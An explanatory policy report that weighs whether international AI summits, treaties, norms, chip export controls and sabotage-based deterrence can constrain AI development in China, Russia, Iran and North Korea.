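# Whether international summits and forums can constrain authoritarian states' AI development

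## What international meetings can agree, and which states are in question

Since November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, governments have met repeatedly to agree on rules for developing and using artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these meetings are summits, where leaders or ministers gather and usually issue a joint text. Others take place in forums, standing or recurring bodies such as UN conferences, where states negotiate or exchange views. Much of the debate among AI policy researchers is about whether these meetings can limit what authoritarian states do with AI. Authoritarian states are those whose citizens cannot remove their rulers through free elections, and the four that matter most here are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The question is difficult partly because the word "agreement" covers texts of very different strength.

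Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). Russia, Iran and North Korea were not among them. The participants "resolve to work together in an inclusive manner", encourage developers to offer "context-appropriate transparency", and accept that their policies may differ with national circumstances. The declaration contains no numerical targets and no verification procedure, so a government could sign it and fully comply without changing anything at home.

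By contrast, New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, set numerical limits and gave each side ways to check the other's compliance. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) lists the limits for each side as 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all, deployed or not. The two governments had seven years to meet these limits, and both did so by the deadline of 5 February 2018. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research and advocacy group, each side had to report its warheads, missiles and delivery systems within 45 days of the treaty's entry into force. The two then updated the figures every six months, and the treaty allowed 18 on-site inspections a year, at which visiting inspectors could count the reentry vehicles (the cones that carry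 warheads) on a missile. If Russia had deployed 2,000 warheads, it would have broken the treaty, and American inspectors would have had a fair chance of finding out.

### The ladder of instruments

Between a statement of good intentions and an inspected treaty there are several rungs, and it helps to know what each can legally require.

The least binding document a meeting can produce is a chair's summary, which the host writes and issues on its own authority. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) is a statement by the United Kingdom alone. No other government has agreed to the wording, so it commits none of them to anything.

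A political declaration, such as the Bletchley text, is a voluntary commitment that states negotiate and endorse without taking on any legal obligation. A government that ignores its declaration may lose some reputation but breaks no law. A non-binding declaration can still include exact figures, just as a binding treaty can be vague, but more specific texts tend to attract fewer endorsements. On the second day at Bletchley Park, a smaller group issued a statement on testing advanced models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, but not China.

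Companies can also make pledges. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen large AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising among other things to publish their safety protocols (Csernatoni, 2024, *The AI Governance Arms Race*). Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Such a pledge covers a company's own models and puts no obligation on any state, so a Chinese company's signature does not restrict what the Chinese army does.

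Resolutions of the UN General Assembly rank somewhat higher, because nearly every state in the world can vote on them. The Assembly decides by majority, so no single government can block a resolution. Under the UN Charter, however, its resolutions on matters of this kind are recommendations. Lawyers sometimes cite them as evidence that a customary rule is forming, but that process is slow and open to dispute. The Security Council is the only UN body that can impose obligations on a state against its will, and China and Russia each hold a veto there.

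Treaties and protocols bind the states that join them under international law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, has drawn up one for AI, a framework convention meant to keep AI systems in line with rights and democratic principles. Csernatoni calls it the first legally binding treaty of its type, but says it has few obligations, no strong system for reporting or enforcing compliance, and unclear coverage of national security uses. None of the four authoritarian states took part in negotiating it.

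The strongest form of agreement is a treaty with verification, such as New START, which gives each party a way to check whether the others are complying. Legal force entitles parties to object to a violation, but they also need evidence of it, which inspections can provide. No AI agreement has yet reached this level.

### How states join, leave and block

A state consents to be bound by a treaty when it ratifies it, normally after its legislature approves. Signing shows only an intention to join and carries a light duty to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. A state that neither signs nor ratifies has no obligations under the treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2016) shows the sequence. The two presidents signed in April 2010. The US Senate gave its consent that December by 71 votes to 26, both houses of the Russian parliament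 approved in late January 2011, and the treaty entered into force on 5 February, when the two foreign ministers exchanged the instruments of ratification.

States can also leave, so even the strongest kind of agreement holds only as long as the parties want it to. New START let either side withdraw on three months' notice if it judged for itself that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. Russia never used this clause, but in February 2023 it announced that it was suspending the treaty, a step the text did not provide for. Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* reports that in September 2025 Moscow proposed that both sides keep to the central limits for a year after the treaty ran out, that Washington did not respond, and that the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

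What a forum can agree depends partly on how it adopts decisions. Many forums, including the UN talks on autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action), work by consensus, meaning that a decision passes only if no participating state objects. A single government can therefore block a proposal, or accept it only in exchange for weaker wording. Negotiators can instead move to a forum that votes, or write a treaty among willing states. But the objectors then stay out, and a treaty does not bind states that have not joined it. This leaves anyone hoping to limit Russia or China with an awkward choice, because the consensus rule that keeps those governments taking part also lets them block limits.

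### What counts as a constraint

In this report, an agreement constrains a state if it makes the state do less, or act differently, than it would have without the agreement. This test is stricter than compliance, which only means that the state does what the agreement requires.

If a government would have deployed 1,400 warheads anyway, it complies fully with a cap of 1,550, but the cap has changed nothing. If it would otherwise have deployed 2,200, the ceiling under the previous treaty, the cap has reduced its deployment by 650 warheads. An inspector would find the arsenal lawful in both cases. An agreement can also have an effect despite violations, because a state that cheats a little may still be doing much less than it would have done without a limit.

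Nobody can observe what a state would have done without an agreement, so researchers have to estimate it, for instance from the state's plans before it joined, the conduct of similar states that stayed out, or what happens after the agreement lapses. The end of New START provides evidence of the last kind. If the United States or Russia now deploys well over the treaty's limit of 1,550 strategic warheads, that will suggest the treaty had been restraining it, though a change in the political climate could produce the same rise.

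Two features of agreements make the estimate harder. States mainly join agreements they would have followed anyway (the selection effect), so high compliance may be weak evidence that an agreement constrains them. Agreements also differ in depth, meaning how far they require states to depart from what they would otherwise do. If Russia promised at a summit never to train a model more capable than the best American one, for example, it would keep the promise without having to change its behavior.

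### Four different targets

People who ask whether international meetings can restrain AI in authoritarian states often have different activities in mind, and an agreement that covers one may not affect the others.

The Bletchley Declaration mostly addresses the development of frontier models. Developing them takes a great deal of compute, the processing power of specialised chips in data centres, so only a few companies and governments can do it.

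Military AI systems can be trained on a much smaller scale. In *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI*, Shilov (2026) reports that a Chinese company, Chang Guang Satellite Technology, trained a system to recognise military objects on sixteen graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computation. Two ordinary AI servers can hold that many. A limit on giant training runs would not cover work on this scale, however well it was inspected.

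The same case involves exports, since according to Shilov a Chinese firm also sold Iran a satellite, which Tehran used to target American bases in Saudi Arabia and Jordan. Governments can export such hardware, finished AI services, or the models themselves, and a model that anyone can download cannot be recalled after its release.

Domestic surveillance is probably the hardest use of AI to limit through diplomacy. Two rivals may each accept fewer missiles because each fears the other's, but no such bargain exists over the cameras a government uses to watch its own citizens. Foreign inspectors would also be examining the system that keeps the rulers in power. The Bletchley Declaration mentions privacy and human rights in general terms but does not mention surveillance or weapons.

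### Where the four states stand in late 2026

China is the only one of the four near the frontier of AI development. Its best models are some months behind the strongest American ones, and its developers release many of them with open weights, so anyone can download and run them on their own machines. Because China is a supplier, its decisions affect many users outside the country. China makes its own AI chips and also uses American ones. The A800 in the satellite company's servers is a reduced version that Nvidia designed for Chinese buyers after the United States imposed export controls (national rules restricting sales to named countries). The United States later barred sales of the A800 to China too. The Chinese government's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent" warfare as on the horizon.

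Russia is far behind the leading countries in AI. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, describes GigaChat, the main Russian-made model, as a niche product for the domestic market and above all for the state sector. He blames Russia's weak position on weak property rights and concentrated power, along with the war in Ukraine, sanctions and the emigration of specialists. BFM.ru's *«Сбер» и «Яндекс» признали отставание российской ИИ-отрасли от Китая и США* (2026) reported in September that Sber, the state-controlled bank behind GigaChat, and its rival Yandex both admitted to trailing China and the United States, even though their heads of AI might be expected to promote their products.

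Russian businesses have responded by using foreign models. The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026) cites one large cloud provider whose customers ran 400 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process) through Chinese models in the first half of 2026, eleven times the total for all of 2025. Other businesses pay intermediaries for access to foreign systems. CNews' *Российский бизнес тратит 100-150 миллионов в месяц на «серый» доступ* (2026) put this grey market, which barely existed a year earlier, at 100 to 150 million roubles a month. Dependence on Chinese models is risky because Beijing may restrict foreigners' access to its future models, according to Стаценко's *Китай может ограничить иностранцам доступ к передовым ИИ-моделям*, though the Russian technology companies he consulted saw no cause for panic.

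Chips are Russia's tighter bottleneck. The Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that imports of graphics processors and similar chips in 2024 were 84 percent below their level before the 2022 invasion, though the figure leaves out some shipments through third countries. In May 2026 Sber said it was looking for Chinese chips to run GigaChat. The Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* describes a supply that comes entirely through grey-market channels. But small numbers of chips are enough for battlefield use. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that Russia's V2U attack drone uses an Nvidia module to search for and select targets on its own. The Atlantic Council also notes that a law in force since September 2026 makes promoting Russian models abroad a national goal.

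Iran has large AI ambitions but little hardware. The National's *Smart drones and smuggled chips* (2025) says Iran officially aims to be among the world's top ten AI powers by 2032. It also reports the Revolutionary Guard's announcement that its drones had fired missiles that locked on to moving targets autonomously, but the evidence for this is the Guard's own statement. The Financial Times' *How Iran’s military harnesses ChatGPT* says the country "still lags far behind" but is skilled at AI-generated propaganda. In practice, Iran adapts what others have built. The Washington Institute's *Iran and the AI Threats We Cannot See* (2026) finds that Iran and its proxies use AI for warfare, repression and propaganda, and that they especially use open-weight models, which users can alter more easily.

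Sanctions bar Iran from buying advanced chips, but smugglers have supplied some. Iran's arms industry depends more broadly on foreign civilian goods with military uses. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports in *Preventing Iran's Military Reconstitution* that much of this trade used to pass through the United Arab Emirates. After the American and Israeli strikes of 2026, it expects the trade to shift to routes through Pakistan and the Caspian Sea, and to direct purchases from China.

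North Korea is furthest from building a frontier model and perhaps has the clearest idea of what it wants AI for. 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) describes North Korean IT workers who take remote jobs abroad under false identities. They alter their voices and faces in interviews, feed the interviewer's questions to a language model, and send their wages to the regime. State hackers use similar tools to write malicious code and phishing emails. *The Offline Turn*, by cyberwarrior76, repeats a claim that one hacking group now runs language models on its own servers, where no foreign provider could watch it or cut it off, but the only source for this is the South Korean security firm Genians.

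North Korea's military uses of AI appeared to 38 North to be at an early stage in February 2026, but they have Kim Jong Un's attention. In October he attended what South Korea's Unification Ministry called the North's first exhibition devoted solely to drones. ABC News' *North Korea's Kim calls for rapid expansion of drone technology* (2026) adds that North Korean troops sent to fight for Russia have probably brought back experience of drone warfare. NK News' *North Korea uses older Nvidia, Qualcomm tech to boost AI capabilities* reports a South Korean institute's finding that the country relies on older American graphics cards and processors for military work, surveillance and hacking. Daily NK's *North Korea smuggles high-end computers and GPUs from China* cites a source in China on how some of the equipment is smuggled in.

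An agreement to limit frontier development would therefore constrain China substantially but the other three hardly at all. It might still affect them indirectly. If Beijing agreed to hold back its most capable open models, for example, Russian companies would feel the effects even if Moscow had signed nothing. Limits on military use, by contrast, would restrict things all four governments are now doing or trying to do.

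### Three views

Some observers hold that meetings cannot bind these states, because no higher authority can enforce their promises and a ruler who doesn't answer to voters faces few consequences for breaking them. Others think meetings gradually constrain these states, as repeated negotiation creates norms that even reluctant governments find hard to defy. A third view is that the meeting matters less than whether each state gains from a limit and whether the others can inspect its compliance.

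## The case that meetings cannot bind authoritarian states

Sceptics point out that no higher authority can make any government keep a promise. Chatham House, a London foreign policy institute, finds that most international institutions lack the means to enforce limits on AI, and that the UN generally cannot override a sovereign government on technology. If China agreed to a cap on training runs and then exceeded it, the other parties could protest, retaliate or leave the agreement, but no court could send officers to close the data centre.

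Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) build on the same premise in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that without a central authority, states have to put their own strength first, because threats can appear without warning and nobody is certain to help.

Sceptics add that authoritarian rulers can hide a breach more easily than elected ones. American chip policy shows how much becomes public in an open system. In November 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives disclosed that the administration had approved the sale of 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies in six months, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had pressed his staff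 to speed up approvals, according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. If the United States had signed a treaty capping such sales, Congress and the press would have exposed a breach within months. No committee of China's legislature could publish the army's chip purchases against the Communist Party's wishes, and no Soviet newspaper reported the biological weapons programme that Moscow ran for years after joining the treaty banning such weapons. Exposure would also do these rulers less harm. Kim Jong Un, for example, does not risk losing the next election, as a prime minister caught breaking a popular treaty might.

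The value of AI is another obstacle. Chatham House describes artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work, as a prize that Washington and Beijing each hope will give them an unmatchable advantage. It puts China's AI investment for 2025 at $98 billion, up 48 percent in a year. AI also has both civilian and military uses. A government can scrap a missile without harming its hospitals or banks, but its army and its economy often depend on the same chips and models.

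Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out this reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each do better by defecting although both would gain from cooperating. If both countries hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Racing has a higher payoff whatever the other side does (4 rather than 3, or 2 rather than 0), so both race and end up with 2. A joint declaration doesn't change these payoffs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this model because they think a race makes catastrophe so much more likely that even the probable winner would be better off without one. But their argument can only change what a government does if the government believes it.

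Finally, sceptics expect states to sign agreements that do not constrain them and block the rest. After the Seoul summit in May 2024, The Washington Times (2024) quoted Geoffrey Cain, who has written a book on Chinese surveillance, as saying that voluntary company pledges would not solve "a problem as enormous as this one". One Chinese company, Zhipu, had signed the pledges. China attended the summit but did not join the leaders' declaration, and Russia stayed away. Daniel Pinkston, who teaches space and cyber security at Troy University, told the paper that the authoritarian bloc would use whatever it had to further its political aims. If a text might constrain a government, that government can use the consensus rule against it, as Russia has done at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. Chatham House warns that UN negotiations on AI may sink to the lowest common denominator for the same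 reason.

### Why good compliance may mean little

One objection is that states mostly keep their treaties. In the early 1990s several scholars, including the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes, concluded that compliance was generally good and that punishment had little to do with it. They attributed most breaches to vague wording, a lack of administrative capacity, or social and economic changes that governments could not control. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996) accepted this finding but rejected the lesson the scholars drew from it.

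In one analogy, a school board member wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done any harm. She goes to concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75 percent less than before, and in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras make about equally few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier pieces. Governments similarly choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect the parties to break. A high rate of compliance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the agreements require states to change their behavior.

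Their model shows why deeper agreements need more enforcement. Suppose a state that cheats makes a one-time gain *g* before the others react. The others then abandon the agreement for *T* rounds, and each of those rounds costs the cheat a loss *l*. Because governments care less about later losses than about present gains, the model multiplies each loss by a discount factor *δ*, slightly below 1, for every round of delay. Cheating does not pay as long as

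*g* ≤ *l*(*δ* + *δ*² + … + *δ*ᵀ)

In the race described above, a cheat gains 1 (4 instead of 3) and then loses 1 in each round of punishment (2 instead of 3). With the discount factor of 0.95 that Downs and colleagues use, the loss from one round is worth only 0.95, so deterrence takes two rounds. If a deeper agreement raised the gain from cheating to 6, deterrence would take eight rounds. No punishment of this kind could deter a gain above 19, the total discounted loss from endless punishment. In the article's own example, two countries with tariffs of 100 percent agree to lower them. A cut of 5 percent needs a threat of two rounds of retaliation, and even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37 percent.

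Frontier AI could be a harder case than tariffs because the formula assumes there will be a next round. If cheating let a state build AI powerful enough to dominate its rivals, as Hendrycks and colleagues fear, the rivals might never get the chance to punish it.

The history that Downs and colleagues reviewed mostly fits their argument. The first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, in 1972, froze the number of land-based missile launchers about where it stood, and the second would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent. Complying with such limits required little sacrifice. When governments wanted deeper cooperation on trade, they also strengthened enforcement. Under the old trade rules, the losing party could veto a ruling against it, but under the founding rules of the World Trade Organization, retaliation was approved automatically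 unless every member objected. Similarly, limits on oil tankers dumping oil at sea had little effect between 1954 and 1978. Compliance became almost perfect after new rules required tankers to have separate ballast tanks and let ports detain ships without the right certificate. Detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day.

The treaties that cut nuclear arsenals at the end of the Cold War fit the argument of Downs and colleagues less well, because they were deep but had no provisions for punishment. They reply that one cannot measure the treaties' depth against the plans of a Soviet system that then ceased to exist. This reply is fair for the 1991 strategic arms treaty but weaker for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, signed when few people expected the Soviet Union to collapse. Downs and colleagues also admit that their argument fails if most international problems give states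 little reason to cheat.

### How much of the argument is about authoritarian states

Most of these arguments apply equally to democracies. The lack of a world enforcer affects every government, and the model of Downs and colleagues does not include regime type. Their leading example of cheating is the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, under which an aircraft carrier converted from a battle cruiser could displace at most 33,000 tons. Two American carriers came closer to 36,000, while a Japanese and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20 percent. On AI, Chatham House says the United States has no incentive to constrain its companies through an international agreement when it could regulate them at home, and notes that Washington has withdrawn from climate accords and the World Health Organization.

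Only the argument from secrecy clearly distinguishes authoritarian states from democracies, and it supports a narrower conclusion than sceptics draw. If nobody inside a country can report a breach, outsiders need their own way to detect it, and the main obstacle is access. Chatham House holds that China cannot accept verification that opens its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training processes to third parties. American companies guard theirs too, though a court or Congress can sometimes force disclosure. Openness doesn't guarantee a response either. Downs and colleagues cite a historian's finding that Washington missed most of Japan's naval violations and that domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew about. How often each kind of government breaks its treaties is a separate statistical question.

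An agreement can also work without an enforcer above the parties, because the parties can punish one another. Downs and colleagues suspect that this decentralised enforcement is usually the most effective kind. Between 1974 and 1994, the United States imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half of the cases it took to the world trade body, without waiting for that body to act. Russia had a reason to respect New START's warhead limit even if no court could punish it, because the United States could have exceeded the limit in return. Other agreements give the parties little reason to cheat. Neither Moscow nor Washington would have gained much by cutting the emergency hotline they set up in 1963. Downs and colleagues concede that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have produced more cooperation than all enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

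The lack of a world government does not by itself prove that meetings cannot bind authoritarian states, because the same argument would rule out New START and most trade treaties. The sceptics' case is strongest where cheating would bring a huge gain, outsiders could not detect it, and they would have no time to respond. A secret project to build dominant AI might fit that description, but an autonomous drone fits it much less well because an enemy can shoot one down and take it apart.

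### Chip export controls

Many sceptics would rather limit what a rival can buy than ask it to limit itself. The main tool is US export controls on advanced AI chips, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers. Anyone exporting a chip above the bureau's performance thresholds to a restricted country needs a licence, as does anyone reselling it there from a third country. The rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, including the most advanced ones from Taiwan. Unlike a treaty, these controls don't need the consent of the country they target.

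It does depend on the will of the country applying it, and American policy has changed direction several times. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, says the controls have expanded "in fits and starts" since October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme, which the Trump administration dropped four months later without enforcing it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then loosened the rules for certain chips going to China and Macau, replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. The 879,000 approvals, for chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD, date from around this period. They included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba.

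In November 2026 Washington tightened the rules again to cover remote use of chips. The earlier controls covered only shipments, so a Chinese company that could not import a chip could still rent time on one in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that supplies a significant amount of compute to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo. That group includes all four states considered here. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than twenty embargoed countries. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk of diversion, though it exempts American-owned companies that meet reporting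 requirements. It took effect on 19 November, and data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" compute as 12 million units of total processing performance, the bureau's measure of chip power. That equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which are powerful though no longer its best and score about 15,800 each. The sixteen chips that Chang Guang Satellite Technology used to train its military recognition system would total less than one percent of the threshold. The rule also excludes systems that recommend products or posts, so regulators need to know what a customer is using the chips for as well as how many it rents. The licence requirement applies only if the seller has "knowledge" of the end use, which is why the bureau tells sellers to investigate who owns their customers.

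China's lag of some months behind the American frontier is consistent with the controls having slowed Chinese developers, but some gap would probably exist without them because the United States started ahead and, as Chatham House notes, outspends China. A gap of months also means that the controls have not kept China away from the frontier. Their effect on Russia looks clearer because its chip imports fell steeply, though Russian attack drones still carry Nvidia modules.

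Smuggling weakens the controls by an unknown amount. American officials are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers, on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, but it is unclear how many of those chips reached China. According to the official timeline in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the following month. Even with Singapore's help, investigators needed a long time to establish where one large customer's chips had gone.

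Beijing also restricts chip imports, which makes the American controls harder to evaluate. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By August, ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*), though Washington had already approved far more. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) explains that China was licensing imports case by case, that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, and that domestic chips were taking over the Chinese market. Beijing's policy was limiting deliveries of these chips more than Washington's was. American controls probably encouraged the switch to Chinese chips,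 and Washington can achieve less by withholding American chips as that switch continues.

Washington can also trade away the controls. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reported the November rule as President Trump was travelling to meet Xi Jinping. According to ABC News, Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed earlier restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule, which is unusual for the issuing agency to announce. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that chips were still in dispute after the two leaders met on 19 November. Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

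Even so, the controls have probably constrained large-scale AI training in China more than any summit text, because they affect what its companies can obtain whether or not Beijing agrees. They do little about surveillance or small military systems, and they rely heavily on other governments' cooperation. Senators want to compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers. Under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and other penalties.

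### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues support chip controls mainly as a way to keep AI from terrorists and small pariah states, much as governments restrict uranium. They propose deterrence for great powers, and call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would strike back.

If China learned that an American project was close to superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks, it would have a strong reason to stop the project. If the Americans lost control of the system, China would be in danger along with everyone else, and if they kept control, they might be able to dominate China. China might start with a cyberattack that quietly spoils the training run and, in the extreme case, bomb the data centre. The United States would have the same reason to stop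 a Chinese project. If each side expects this response, neither should try to pull far ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the AI powers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they want governments to communicate their steps of escalation clearly, build data centres far from cities and make them more transparent to rivals.

Deterrence of this kind needs a line that both sides can see. Anyone can tell whether a nuclear bomb has gone off, but a training run may give no clear sign of when it becomes dangerous. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the threat would require red lines that states can monitor, the ability to carry out sabotage, and a credible will to do it. It adds that AI projects would have to be secure enough to keep their models from terrorists, yet open enough for rival states to watch and sabotage them. Bombing a data centre would be a drastic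 step between countries at peace, and most past sabotage took place in wartime. One exception was the Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that sabotage could escalate into war, and that the threat works only if the governments concerned already believe in it. They also expect the threat to be temporary, because as chips and algorithms improve, developers will need less hardware for a given capability and rivals will find the projects harder to detect and attack. They still leave some room for carefully designed deterrence alongside cooperation.

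No government is publicly known to have slowed an AI project because it feared sabotage, so the evidence that this threat constrains anyone is weaker than the evidence for chip controls or for an inspected treaty such as New START, which at least produced warhead counts that each side could check. The scheme would also do nothing about surveillance or battlefield drones, since it applies only to bids for dominance. Its own conditions for stability call for diplomacy too, because two governments that want to explain their red lines and let each other see into their data centres will have to meet and agree on how to do it.

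## The case that meetings constrain states gradually through norms

Other researchers think that governments that keep meeting come to share definitions, routines and expectations, which change what officials do even when nobody could force them to. They think a focus on punishment misses much of how agreements work. Lawyers have developed one version of this argument by asking why states miss their treaty obligations, and political scientists have developed another by tracing how conduct such as using poison gas came to look unacceptable.

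### Why states miss their obligations

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that states tend to keep their treaties. They call this an assumption because nobody can measure it. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but always respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to turn that record into a compliance rate.

The reasons given for expecting states to comply with treaties are mostly mundane. Governments lack the staff to keep reassessing whether each treaty still benefits them, so officials follow the existing rules. Long negotiations also change how a government sees its interests, because its ministries have to debate the issue among themselves. As far as outsiders could tell, Soviet ministries did this in much the same way as American ones, though the process was more compartmentalized.

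The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, shows how a lack of capacity can lead to breaches. It required members to report their use of ozone-depleting chemicals each year. Four years later, only about half had fully done so, and most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help. Chayes and Chayes attribute other shortfalls to the time an economy takes to change. If most breaches have causes like these, then talks, reporting and assistance will improve compliance more cheaply than sanctions.

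Suppose China agreed to register every AI training run above a certain size. Chinese and foreign officials might disagree in good faith about whether several linked runs count as one, and a provincial regulator might have nobody able to audit a data centre. Regular meetings of technical staff could solve both problems.

The theory fits rules that a government applies to companies better than it fits limits on the government's own conduct. Chayes and Chayes observe that any state, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and no army needs foreign assistance to stop using a drone that picks its own targets. Chayes and Chayes also accept that some states joined human rights treaties with no serious intention of keeping them. And if Downs and colleagues are right that states mostly sign undemanding treaties, better administration will mainly improve compliance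 with rules that change little.

A Soviet radar station at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia is a useful test because an authoritarian state built it in what most observers considered a deliberate breach of a treaty. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. This one stood some 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointed across Siberia. The Soviet government insisted that it was for tracking objects in space, but after years of argument it admitted the breach and agreed to eliminate the station. The United States never seriously tried to leave the treaty over the breach, but it did make progress on new arms agreements depend on resolving the dispute, so talk alone probably doesn't explain the result.

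### How a norm takes hold

A norm is a standard of appropriate behavior for a particular kind of actor, such as a doctor or a state. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes three stages by which norms take hold. Campaigners first persuade some governments to adopt the norm. Once enough have done so, others follow quickly because their leaders want to look legitimate, fit in, or think well of themselves. Eventually people stop debating the norm and take it for granted, as most now do with women's right to vote.

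The turning point between the first two stages rarely comes before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. Women's suffrage took more than eighty years, from 1848 to 1930, to reach twenty countries, then spread to about 48 more in the next twenty. The campaign against landmines moved much faster. About 60 states supported a ban in May 1997, and 124 had joined the treaty process by December.

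Authoritarian states are a problem for this account. Finnemore and Sikkink find that little changes before the turning point without a strong domestic movement. For example, no country gave women the vote before 1930 without heavy pressure from suffrage organisations at home. A Chinese campaign against police use of facial recognition could not organise on that scale. But after the turning point, governments adopt norms even without domestic pressure, so an authoritarian state might still adopt a norm late to keep up with its peers.

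Late joining may not be enough for frontier AI, because a limit on dangerous models would need China from early on. China would be what Finnemore and Sikkink call a critical state, one without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose. Petrova finds that the norms banning landmines and cluster munitions spread quickly even though the United States, Russia and China opposed them, and argues that such opposition can help a norm take off. But neither ban restrained Russia in Ukraine, where its army has laid mines across large areas since 2022.

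### The nuclear taboo

The best-known norm in international security is the nuclear taboo, the belief that no state should be the first to use nuclear weapons. American leaders did not expect it; in 1956 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff predicted that the world would accept the use of these weapons as soon as people could get them. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, attributes the taboo partly to a mass movement, the UN and states without nuclear weapons, all of which pressed for it despite American resistance. American approval of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki fell from about 86 percent in 1945 to just over half in 1994.

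The Soviet Union promoted the norm while building its own arsenal. In 1950 the communist-led World Peace Council started a petition to ban nuclear weapons, and 500 million people signed it. A ban would have weakened Moscow less than Washington, because the Soviet Union had the larger conventional army. Tannenwald thinks the campaign still mattered. Both superpowers came to feel they had to attend disarmament talks to look legitimate, and their attendance, even when cynical, spread the idea that nuclear weapons were different from other weapons.

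Her evidence is about American decisions, so it cannot show that the taboo restrained Soviet or Chinese leaders. The taboo may be weak even among Americans. *Atomic Aversion*, a survey experiment, found that the public had only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons and judged their use mostly by its military usefulness.

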